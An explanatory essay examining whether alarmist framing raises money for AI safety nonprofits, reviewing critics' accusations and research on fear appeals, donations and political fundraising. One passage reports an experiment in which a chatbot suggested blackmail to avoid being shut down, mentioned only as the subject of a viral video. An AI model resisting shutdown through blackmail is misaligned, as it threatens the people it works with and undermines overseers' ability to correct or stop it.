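# Does alarmist framing raise money for AI safety nonprofits?

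## The claim that predictions of catastrophe bring in donations

AI safety nonprofits are charities and research groups that try to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do. Some do technical research, some draft policy, and some mostly warn the public. Many of their staff believe that AI systems far more capable than people could kill everyone on Earth, and a few organisations put that belief at the centre of what they publish. Because these nonprofits depend mainly on gifts and grants, some people have suspected for years that they predict catastrophe to attract donations. How much money a warning raises doesn't show whether it is true.

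David Wojick, a policy analyst who advises the American advocacy group CFACT, compares AI safety groups with environmental campaigners in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*. He writes, "The bigger the scare the more money you can get."

People much closer to the field have made a similar charge. In early 2026, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, argued in the comments on an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The essay, co-written by Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. One reader objected that Barnett's company gave him a motive to play down the danger. Another, Yarrow Bouchard, applied the same kind of objection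 to Yudkowsky and Soares, who work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that moved from alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to public warnings about superintelligence. Bouchard wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was very low. Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, answered that neither salary is large by the standards of the AI industry. A commenter named David T replied that this only underlined "just how lucrative peddling doom has become for MIRI".

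Neither critic was accusing anyone of fraud. Bouchard later explained that the charge was meant to show how easily it can be made against either side, and David T did not think Yudkowsky was motivated by money.

Some critics suspect motives other than donations. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween 2024 letter in the newsletter The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed five incentives for spreading fear of AI. Companies that train large models can use it to push regulation onto their competitors. Entrepreneurs can use it to excite investors, who may infer that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world is worth a lot. Fear is also an easy way to get attention. Companies and legislators can use it to pose as saviours. And new rules create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply with them. Ng did not list donations to nonprofits. The closest he came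 was saying that people who start with mild warnings get "attention, praise or other rewards" and grow more alarmist over time, though he added that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the accusation involving the largest sums. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his argument that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors has paid to make them distrust it. Sacks relied on the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Her total passes $1 billion only when it includes $665 million belonging to the Future of Life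 Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In a post reproduced on *Test Information Space*, a page of bookmarks, she explains that two summaries of public data gave $500 million and $883 million without that money.

Weiss-Blatt names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest of these donors. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, and most of its money comes from the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum share this view, and that Open Philanthropy supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. In the reply Roytburg quotes, the spokesperson disputed the description of the work but did not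 address the sums.

### Three claims inside one accusation

These critics are making at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

Wojick's slogan means that a more frightening appeal brings a charity donations that a calmer one would not have raised.

A different claim is that donors who already worry about AI choose organisations that share their worry, so the appeal need not persuade anyone. Bouchard's thought experiment fits this claim at least as well as the first. If MIRI announced that the risk was tiny, its donors might well leave, but so would the donors of a malaria charity that announced that malaria was harmless. That shows that donors care about the cause, but not whether a scarier letter about it raises more than a sober one. Kwa guessed that donors who share MIRI's general outlook would mostly stay after such an announcement,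 and that a milder message might raise more because it would be closer to mainstream opinion. Yudkowsky replied that he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who had been funding a direct attempt to build AI, that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right. In the early 2020s he declared that technical alignment work would not finish in time. If he had to change course again, he wrote, "history suggests that I would not be out of a job". But two changes are little evidence, and both were towards more worry about AI, so they do not show what donors would do if MIRI moved the other way.

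Then there is the claim that funders pay people to spread alarm. This is Sacks's claim, and it runs from money to message, the reverse of Wojick's. In Sacks's telling the billionaires already believed in the danger, or at any rate had already decided to pay, and what they bought was a change in public opinion. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Suppose he is right about everything. It would still not follow that a single frightening sentence had ever caused a single extra gift. (The poll is weak evidence even for his own claim, since China and the United States differ in a good many ways besides the spending of American philanthropists.)

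The same claim has been around since at least June 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay for his firm a16z, borrowed a distinction from Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "bootleggers", who stood to profit from the ban. Andreessen put professional AI risk researchers among the bootleggers, writing that "They are paid to be doomers". In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt attributes the influence of the extinction argument to the half a billion dollars that effective altruist funders had by then put behind it. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) applies the idea to journalism, complaining that two of the three reporters behind a *TIME* cover story on AI had ties to a fellowship programme in Moskovitz's network. The article concedes that the concerns about AI may still be well founded.

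There is decent evidence that some funders pay for warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a programme through which the Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel drew about 8,000 over 2025 and 2026. But the Inquirer presents this as a change of strategy, after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions. It also notes that some of the videos leave out the direst forecasts. The institute's planned spending would come to $1.2 million a year, a small part of the billion that Sacks had in mind.

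Wojick moves between two claims within a few lines. He writes that effective altruist funders collect money and pass it to action groups, which then raise the alarm that the funders are paying them to address. In that account, the funding produces the message. He then adds that raising the alarm is part of fundraising, which implies that the message also attracts funding. Together, the claims could describe a cycle in which alarm attracts grants and grants pay for more alarm. That cycle would require the people who control the money to respond to how loud the alarm is, and Wojick offers no evidence that they do.

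Weiss-Blatt, whose figures Sacks used, has also collected some of the better evidence against the claim about wording. Her Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, accuses leading effective altruists of recruiting donors with appeals about global poverty while keeping quiet about AI, the cause they cared about more. She quotes Jonas Vollmer, whose organisation prioritised causes affecting the long-term future, saying in 2018 that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". She also quotes Yudkowsky arguing in 2015 that extinction risk must not be the public face of the movement, because only something like sending money to Africa is immediately recognisable as good. If talk of extinction had reliably raised money from the public, these people had every reason to notice, yet they were telling each other to hide it. However, the remarks date from before ChatGPT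 made AI a household subject. They also compare one cause with another, and frightening letters about AI could raise more than other letters about AI even if malaria is an easier cause to raise money for.

### Alarmist framing and additional money

So the claim about wording needs a definition of the wording. Alarmist framing means presenting AI risk so that its size, nearness or certainty is the main point, in order to arouse fear. The term carries no judgment about whether the warning is false. It also differs from believing that the risk is high. Take an imaginary institute that tests AI models and believes that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction this century. It could write to donors like this:

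> Our researchers estimate a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. We test whether AI models behave differently when nobody is watching them. A gift of $100 pays for one day of tests.

Or like this:

> There is a ten per cent chance that AI kills you, your children and everyone you have ever met, and it could happen within a few years. We test whether AI models behave differently when nobody is watching them. A gift of $100 pays for one day of tests. Please give before it is too late.

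The two letters give the same estimate, describe the same work and state the same price, but only the second is alarmist. A writer could also be alarmist about a much lower number ("would you board a plane with a one in a thousand chance of crashing?"), so the size of the estimate does not determine whether a letter is alarmist.

The distinction is harder to apply to extreme beliefs. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence can hardly say so without making the size and certainty of the danger the main point, even in a flat tone. Complaints about the framing of that person's appeals are often complaints about the belief. An experiment can separate framing from belief by comparing two letters that express the same belief, as above, but a critic who reads only one alarming letter can't make that comparison.

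Additional money means gifts that donors would not have made if the charity had worded its appeal differently. Suppose the institute sends each letter to 1,000 people drawn at random from one mailing list, and the calm letter raises $5,000 while the frightening one raises $7,000. The frightening letter brought in $2,000 of additional money. If $1,500 of that came from people who would otherwise have given in December, the additional money over the whole year is only $500. If those donors would otherwise have given the $500 to another AI safety charity, the institute's gain adds nothing to the field's total funding. The frightening letter can also raise less than the calm one, because alarm may put some readers off.

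Nobody can calculate this difference from a salary or a total of grants. MIRI's pay and Weiss-Blatt's billion are both figures like the $7,000, with no total from a second letter to compare them with. Bouchard and Kwa were in effect guessing what the second letter would have raised, and they guessed in opposite directions.

### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, one can write out what a critic has to believe in order to say that alarmist framing raises money for AI safety nonprofits:

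1. Frightening messages change what people do.
2. They increase gifts, and not only concern.
3. This holds for messages about human extinction from AI.
4. The donors whom such messages move hold enough of the money to matter.
5. Large funders reward alarm, or at least do not penalise it.

Decades of research on health and safety campaigns bear on whether frightening messages change behaviour. The premise that they do would be doubtful if experiments kept finding that a more frightening version of a message made readers more afraid but did not change how they acted.

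The claim about donations would be undermined if frightening appeals made readers more worried, or more willing to sign a petition, but didn't lead them to give more money. The Inquirer reports that one of Drew Spartz's YouTube videos about AI safety, on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video went on to collect 10 million views. Even without a control group, this is a striking example of how wording may affect attention, but watching a video is free, so the views are not evidence that alarming wording raises money.

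Human extinction might also be a special case. It has never happened, and an ordinary donor has no obvious way to prevent it, so warnings about it may not move people as a photograph of a hungry child does. The third premise would fail if extinction framing moved people no more than a calmer message about AI did. Weiss-Blatt seems to hold a similar view. According to Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, she wrote that years of "human extinction" narratives failed to resonate with the public. That is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that the same narratives raise a lot of money from ordinary donors, though it does not affect her argument about billionaires.

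The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic. If small donors supply a share *s* of an organisation's income, and alarm raises their gifts by a proportion *u*, total income rises by a proportion of *s* times *u*. With an illustrative share of 5% and a rise of 20%, total income rises by 1%. If foundations and a few very rich people supply nearly all the money, the claimed effect would therefore be smaller, even if the first three premises were true.

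Among large funders, evidence against the claim would be criteria or past grants that favour things an alarming message does not supply, or cases where they turned organisations away for being too loud. One hint is in *lukeprog's quick takes*, where lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, says most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working mostly out of sight, "not from splashy public communications". This is one person's view of what has worked, not a rule for awarding grants, and lukeprog allows in the same post that public argument may be necessary.

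The fifth premise has a strong form and a weak one. If large funders actively reward alarm, then alarm raises money whatever small donors do, and the argument hardly needs the other four premises. If large funders merely tolerate alarm, the gains must come from the public, and the critic needs all of the first four premises. The argument still needs at least the weak form, because a charity that collects an extra $10,000 from frightened readers of a letter but loses a $500,000 grant over it has lost money overall.

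## How fear appeals work, and when they fail

Psychologists have spent about seventy years testing the first premise, that frightening messages change what people do. Most of their experiments use leaflets, films or advertisements about threats such as smoking, cancer, HIV and dangerous driving. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a threat to get people to take a recommended action. The second imaginary letter is a fear appeal because it warns that AI may kill the reader's children and then asks for $100.

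### Threat and efficacy

These experiments have often given opposite results. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model as an explanation. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), a person who encounters a frightening message makes two judgements, one after the other.

People first judge how serious a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy), relying on past experience if the message addresses neither. The greater the threat seems, the more strongly they react, but their judgment of efficacy determines what they do. If they think they can avert the danger, they try to. Otherwise,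 they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the message as manipulation.

Suppose four people read a leaflet about skin cancer that recommends sunscreen. A roofer who burns every summer believes sunscreen works and is easy to use, so he buys a bottle (high threat, high efficacy). His older colleague is just as worried but thinks the damage is done after thirty summers, so he throws the leaflet away and tells himself that doctors exaggerate (high threat, low efficacy). A nurse who works nights believes in sunscreen but hardly sees the sun, so she does nothing (low threat, high efficacy). Her flatmate, who also works nights and thinks sunscreen is useless, does nothing either (low threat, low efficacy). A scarier leaflet might persuade the nurse to use sunscreen if it convinced her she was in danger, but it would probably make the older roofer even more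 dismissive.

Many Americans reacted as the nurse did when the government announced in 1988 that 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, and a household that found radon could fix the problem fairly easily. Few people responded, because most assumed their own home had less radon than average. Those who thought their home probably had a serious problem were more inclined to test, so a more alarming message might well have helped.

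A charity that writes about extinction should worry most about the older roofer's reaction. Witte lists nuclear fallout, radioactive waste and DNA technology as hazards that people find frightening and feel unable to do much about. AI isn't on her list, but these hazards are all new, poorly understood, potentially catastrophic and outside the individual's control, which is a fair description of extinction from AI. When an audience is already frightened and feels helpless, Witte advises writing about what works and not adding to the threat. She cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident. Only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

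Her account fits campaigning groups badly in one respect. She counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, and so as a failure of communication. That makes sense for an official who wants people to follow safety instructions, but an anti-nuclear charity would welcome the same protest and might raise money at it.

Witte calls the point at which threat overtakes efficacy the critical point. A person with moderate efficacy responds better as the threat grows, but gives up once it passes that point. Witte also tried to calculate this by subtracting a person's threat score from their efficacy score and expecting action if the result is positive. In her example, four threat ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 add up to 22. A person whose efficacy ratings add up to 7 gets −15 and avoids the subject, while a person with 23 gets +1 and acts.

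Nobody could use the formula to work out when a fundraising letter is too alarming. When Witte tried it on students who had read a message about AIDS, she first expressed both scores as distances from the group's average. This makes the average result zero, so some students will always count as overwhelmed, however calm the whole group is. In the first study, of 40 students, those with positive results had better attitudes towards condoms but not reliably stronger intentions to use them, and Witte called her findings preliminary.

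### Two reviews and their advice

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Every experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread.

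One way to picture an effect of that size is to pick one person at random from each group and ask how often the person who saw the fear appeal scores higher. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the chance is

*P* = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For *d* = 0.29 this gives 58%, and a useless message would give 50%.

Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the paper, described the effect in PsyPost's *fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* as "significant though small". She also said that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Under the paper's own conversion, a *d* of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a response by about 1.7. If 10% of people would have acted anyway, about 16% act after the fear appeal, which is a useful gain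 for a health campaign but less than double.

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that did not. For the random pair, those effects correspond to 62% and 56%. So frightening messages seemed to work without such a statement, but less well. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for types of message, action or audience for which fear appeals made things worse on average, and found none.

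That finding is about averages, and some individual experiments backfired. In one from the review, a frightening message urged people with bulimia to seek help. The effect was 1.40 with a strong efficacy message and −0.60 with a weak one, though each figure rests on only 22 people. In another experiment, on tetanus vaccination, the effect was nearly the same with an efficacy message (0.52) as without one (0.59). Results in this field vary much more than chance alone would produce.

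Two years earlier, *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reviewed much of the same literature with far stricter criteria. It included an experiment only if it varied threat and efficacy independently, so that some participants got both, some got one and some got neither. The experiment also had to measure what people did, not what they thought or intended. In the six studies that met these criteria, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Witte's model implies this interaction. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only when a pilot study has shown that their campaign raises efficacy.

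The two reviews differ less in their findings than in their advice. Both found that a frightening message works when it comes with a convincing remedy, and their estimates of the effect are fairly close, at 0.43 and 0.31. They disagree about frightening messages that lack such a remedy. The larger review found a small positive effect, while the smaller found no effect on behaviour.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score, but people find it easier to disapprove of smoking than to stop. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one the fear appeal made no difference.

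Low efficacy also means different things in the reviews. A message without an efficacy statement may still reach readers who are sure that the remedy works, since most smokers already know that quitting is good for their lungs. The 0.21 may therefore come largely from people whose efficacy was already high. Peters and colleagues suspect that published studies overrepresent such people, because experiments on them are the most likely to produce a significant result, and journals prefer significant results. They required experiments to vary efficacy, hoping to include people with lower efficacy as well.

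But six studies are very few, and even strict studies can have problems. *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation* (Palosaari, Herne and colleagues, 2022) points out that "high" and "low" are relative within each experiment, so low efficacy in one study may count as high in another. It adds that selective publication can distort six careful studies as easily as two hundred loose ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested their own collection for selective publication and found no sign of it, though such tests can miss it. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* describes a later dispute in which Kok and others dismissed the evidence for scary pictures on cigarette packets because the studies had ignored self-efficacy, and several critics replied that this was a one-sided view of the literature.

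A newer review, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), examined the two parts of efficacy separately. It combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and excluded attitudes. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective. Telling people they could carry it out made no detectable difference.

The first premise seems fairly secure if it means only that a frightening message usually influences people a little more than a mild message or no message.

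The calm letter in the imaginary mailing also mentions a 10 per cent chance of extinction, so the critic needs a comparison between a moderately frightening message and a very frightening one. Tannenbaum and colleagues made that comparison in 21 samples and found no clear difference in effect (*d* = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide enough that the extra fear could have modestly helped or hurt.

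Two other results in the same review are relevant to messages about extinction. Messages that stressed only the severity of the danger, not the reader's risk of facing it, improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. And when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages containing the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the rest. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these effects as equal because their confidence intervals just overlap, but that rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which would find a difference. Still, this is one comparison among many, and the messages that mentioned death may have differed from the others in other ways.

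### Protecting oneself and protecting everyone

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who protect themselves. The roofer who buys sunscreen gets the whole benefit, whatever his neighbours do, but when a donor gives $100 to reduce a danger to all of humanity, almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that every dollar contributes equally. A gift of $100 then lowers the donor's own chance of dying that way by one in a billion, which is too little to justify the gift as self-protection. But it lowers everyone else's chance by the same amount, and across eight billion people that saves eight lives on average, which would be very good value for $100. So how effective the gift seems depends on whom the donor cares about and whether they believe the assumption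 about the billion dollars.

Palosaari and colleagues describe climate change as a low-efficacy problem for the same reason: one person's contribution is tiny, although countries acting together can do a lot. In experiments on shared costs and benefits, people on average contribute something, though a perfectly selfish person would give nothing. People also vote even when the effort of getting to the polling station outweighs what they can expect to gain. We can't tell from the self-protection studies how much of that willingness depends on fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, close to the overall figure, but from only 13 samples and with an interval that nearly reaches zero. Their collection includes a 1965 experiment that compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The effects on attitudes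 were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01, but the groups were so small (at most 28 people for each comparison) that the pattern may be due to chance.

Donations suit fear appeals well in some respects. A donation is a single act, and fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended a habit (0.21). Anyone with a bank card and some spare money can also donate, so self-efficacy is rarely the obstacle.

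Both imaginary letters are weak on response efficacy. They state that $100 pays for one day of tests, but neither explains how a day of tests makes extinction less likely, so a reader could believe either letter and still not see how a gift would reduce the danger. The frightening version makes the threat seem worse and nearer without supplying that explanation, which on Witte's account is how a writer pushes a half-convinced reader past the critical point. Going by Bigsby and Albarracín's results, the institute would do better to add a sentence on what its tests have changed, if they have changed anything.

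Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear appeals may also work less well when they come from a self-interested source, but too few studies described the source for them to test this. A charity that warns about AI and asks for donations has an obvious interest in being believed, whereas a health department that warns about tetanus doesn't usually ask the reader for money.

Theories of fear appeals also disagree about the donor who thinks a gift might help a little. The stage model, a rival to Witte's, holds that frightened people want safety so much that they talk themselves into believing in any plausible remedy. It therefore predicts that a frightening letter will bring in a gift from this donor, while Witte's model predicts that the donor is more likely to throw the letter away.

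## What fear does to giving

Palosaari and colleagues designed an experiment that could have supported either Witte's model or the stage model. It is also probably the closest test so far of the second premise, that frightening messages increase donations and not only concern. The experiment concerned climate change rather than AI, but participants had real money to give, and the problem was one that no single donor can do much about.

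### Two dollars and a frightening thought

Palosaari and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed answers from 1,517 of them. About half saw four threatening pictures about climate change and wrote about the future risk they found most threatening. The others saw four neutral pictures, also about climate change, and wrote about the climate topic they knew most about.

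Half of each group then read about the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, an alliance of 53 countries. They learned that giving it about 12 cents would prevent a ton of greenhouse gas emissions, so an average American could offset a year's emissions with about $2. The other half read nothing about the coalition's work. Everyone then had $2 and could give the coalition nothing, $1 or the full amount. The researchers paid people whatever they kept and sent the rest to the coalition.

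| Group | Average fear (0 to 6) | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral task, no information on the coalition | 4.02 | $1.20 |
| Threatening task, no information | 4.23 | $1.21 |
| Neutral task, with information | 3.91 | $1.23 |
| Threatening task, with information | 4.12 | $1.28 |

The threatening task raised fear by 0.21 points, whether or not people had read about the coalition. Gifts went up by 1 cent among people who had not read about it and by 5 cents among those who had. Neither the overall increase nor the gap between the two increases was statistically significant, so the experiment supported neither model.

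The study was large enough to rule out a big effect. Across all four groups, the threatening task added about 3 cents to an average gift of $1.21. The 95% interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 5 cents less to 11 cents more (−4% to +9%). Palosaari and colleagues wanted to be able to detect an increase of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call small and which here meant about 16 cents, or 13%. The interval still allows for a 5% increase, which fundraisers would welcome because it would bring an extra $50,000 a year to a charity that raises $1 million by letter.

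The result also deserves more trust than most in this field, because the journal approved the study's plan before anyone collected data and could not later reject the paper for finding no effect.

The main weakness is that the experiment hardly frightened anyone. Participants' fear varied widely (standard deviation 1.65 points), and the threatening task moved the average by only an eighth of that. Many were afraid of climate change anyway.

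People who were more frightened did give more. The correlation between fear and gifts was 0.34, and someone one point higher on the fear scale gave about 16 cents more on average. If fear caused that whole difference, 0.21 points of extra fear should have added about 3.4 cents to the average gift. The actual increase was 3 cents. The result is equally consistent with fear having no effect on donations and with fear causing the whole difference.

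The correlation probably exaggerates the effect of fear on giving, because people who take climate change seriously are both more afraid of it and more willing to pay to stop it. Participants also rated their fear after deciding what to give, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their gifts. These problems matter less for a claim about wording, because a charity can influence its readers' fear only through words and pictures. Here, the frightening ones produced very little extra fear and very little extra money, if any.

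The same correlation could easily mislead a critic. A survey of an environmental charity's donors would probably find them unusually afraid of climate change, and the critic might conclude that the charity had frightened them into giving. But this experiment found frightened donors even among the people who had looked at neutral pictures.

The study tested the remedy less well than the threat. People who read about the coalition thought it was easier to make up for their emissions, but they were no more convinced that doing so would slow climate change. That second belief, called response efficacy, is the part that mattered in Bigsby and Albarracín's review. Reading about the coalition also made people feel slightly more pressured by the study. The threatening task did not, perhaps because people came up with the frightening thoughts themselves. A donor reading a frightening letter is reading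 someone else's claims and may resist them more.

The $2 was also a windfall, and people may behave differently when they have to find a bank card and give their own money. More people gave the full $2 than gave any other amount, and those people could not have given more however frightened they were.

Both groups in this experiment spent a few minutes thinking about climate change, and that may have mattered more than the tone. Palosaari and colleagues cite an experiment published by T. R. Shrum in 2021, in which people who wrote about climate risks gave more to climate projects than people who wrote about their daily tasks. They suggest that thinking about climate change is enough to increase donations, and that making it more frightening adds little. If the same is true of AI risk, the institute's calm letter would get most of the benefit, because it also mentions a 10 per cent chance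 of extinction.

### Fear compared with hope and guilt

A frightening appeal also competes with appeals to other feelings. *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful?* (Bechtoldt, Keller and colleagues, December 2025) compared three emotional appeals with 301 students at a laboratory in Mainz, Germany. Nearly all of the students earned €4 for turning up and €6 for counting zeros in grids of digits. Each student then watched a video of about four minutes. One video, meant to cause anxiety, showed the consequences of climate change. Another, meant to cause guilt, showed how people had caused it, and a third, meant to give hope, showed how it might be stopped. A control group watched a film about how surfaces reflect sunlight.

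The students then decided how much of their money to give to a tree-planting project in Germany and how much to give to a similar one in Central America. They knew that only one of the two decisions, chosen at random, would count. In the control group, 60% gave something and the average gift was €2.36. In the anxiety video group, 61% gave, but the average gift was lower, at €2.02. Giving was highest after the guilt video (71% and €2.89) and lowest after the hope video (56% and €1.68). With only about 75 students in each group, none of the three video groups differed significantly from the control group in these simple comparisons.

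Bechtoldt and colleagues then looked only at students who donated, adjusting for income, past donations and other characteristics. The anxiety video lowered their average gift by €0.76, a result on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). They call this a drop of about 31%, but they divide by an average that includes students who gave nothing. Donors in the control group gave about €3.90 each, so the drop is closer to 19%.

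The results also call for caution because the videos may have changed who chose to give, in which case the donors being compared would no longer be similar people. In addition, the researchers planned and ran five emotional videos but report only three here. The results don't establish that anxiety reduces gifts, but they show no sign that it increases them.

The guilt video raised the share of students who gave by 14 percentage points after the same adjustments, though this too fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.065). Students reported less guilt after donating, and Bechtoldt and colleagues suggest that people give partly to feel better. That may be why guilt did better than anxiety, since a few euros for trees can make amends for one's own emissions but can't stop floods and heatwaves. AI charities could not easily switch to guilt, because most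 people who read their letters have done nothing to build dangerous AI.

Students who had just watched the hope video, about how climate change could be stopped, gave less than any other group, so a cheerful appeal may not be a good alternative to a frightening one. Perhaps some of the students concluded that other people were already dealing with the problem.

Bechtoldt and colleagues also ran an automated analysis of German charities' web pages and found that hope, anxiety and guilt were all common. This doesn't show that appeals to anxiety raise money, because fundraisers may use them only because they believe they work or are copying one another.

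### A threat with names and a vote

The best evidence for the critics comes from political fundraising. *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (Miller and Krosnick, 2004) tested three versions of a real fundraising letter with NARAL Ohio, an abortion rights group. The letters went to 9,000 women in and around Columbus, Ohio, who were registered Democrats but not members of the group. The women did not know they were in an experiment. The post office returned 1,322 letters, so presumably 7,678 arrived.

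Miller and Krosnick built the control letter from features common to fundraising letters, which they had identified by studying groups as different as Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association. It described the group's goals and past victories, told readers they could make a difference and urged them to act soon. The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were working to outlaw one abortion procedure, ban all abortions except when the woman's life was in danger, and stop women in the armed forces from paying for abortions abroad. The opportunity letter added that powerful members of Congress were working to make abortions easier to get, for instance by ending waiting periods. All of these were real proposals before Congress at the time.

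Six women gave money after the control letter (0.23%), 11 after the threat letter (0.43%) and 10 after the opportunity letter (0.39%). Response rates this low are normal when a group writes to strangers. Miller and Krosnick conclude that threat increased the number of gifts but opportunity did not.

The threat letter drew nearly twice as many gifts as the control letter, but that result rests on only 17 women. If the two letters were equally good, each of those 17 was as likely to have received one as the other. The chance that 11 or more would be in the threat group is then about one in six, the same as the chance of getting at least 11 heads in 17 coin tosses. Miller and Krosnick's statistical model gives a somewhat stronger result, but even they call it marginally significant (*p* < 0.10). The letter that "worked" and the letter that did not differed by a single donor.

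All three letters also came with a postcard to President Clinton, which the women could sign and send back. Of the women who received the threat letter, 0.91% returned the card, compared with 1.08% for the control letter and 1.52% for the opportunity letter. If threats made people more likely to act in general, the threat letter should have increased this rate too.

The letters were a follow-up to surveys that Miller, Krosnick and two colleagues had published in 2002. In those surveys, people who thought powerful politicians were pushing policy in a direction they disliked were more likely to give to interest groups, or to say they would. Seeing a chance of welcome change did not make people more likely to do either. The link between threat and giving was stronger among people who had higher incomes or cared more about the issue. These findings are larger and more consistent than 11 gifts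 against 6, but they have the same problem as the correlation between fear and gifts in the Finnish experiment. People who follow politics closely enough to notice a threat may also be people who donate.

Miller and Krosnick offer two reasons why threat might motivate giving more than opportunity does. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They also tend to do less when they believe others are already working towards the same goal, and a letter about powerful allies in Congress may give them that impression. The second reason would also explain why the hope video did poorly in Mainz.

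Miller and Krosnick define a policy threat as a belief that powerful people are trying to change a policy for the worse. They report earlier work by Miller in which this belief was unrelated to anxiety but still affected political behaviour. So if the threat letter raised money, it may have done so by telling women about bills they had not heard of, rather than by frightening them. Alarmist framing differs because it is meant to arouse fear.

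Other research on political messages has not settled the matter. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that the threat of an unwanted policy change can explain bursts of political activity that people's social background cannot. Cruz Nichols, who studies political activism among Latinos in the United States, argues that threatening messages sometimes stop people from acting by making them feel less able to respond. *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?*, by Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson, reports four field experiments, three of which used phone calls to get people to contact their elected officials. The experiments found little evidence that negative messages about a policy worked better than positive ones. Contacting a politician isn't the same as giving money, but these experiments observed what people did, while the laboratory studies that had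 favoured negative messages mostly asked what people intended to do.

Even if Miller and Krosnick are right that their threat letter brought in more gifts, it had several things that a letter about extinction from AI usually lacks. The group asking for money had opponents in Congress who wanted the bills to pass, and a gift would be too late after the vote. The group lobbied on exactly this issue and could point to past victories. Readers also stood to lose rights they already had.

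The institute's frightening letter has none of these. Nobody in it is trying to bring about extinction. It says "Please give before it is too late" but gives no date for a decision, and a reader can't tell how a day of tests would change the outcome.

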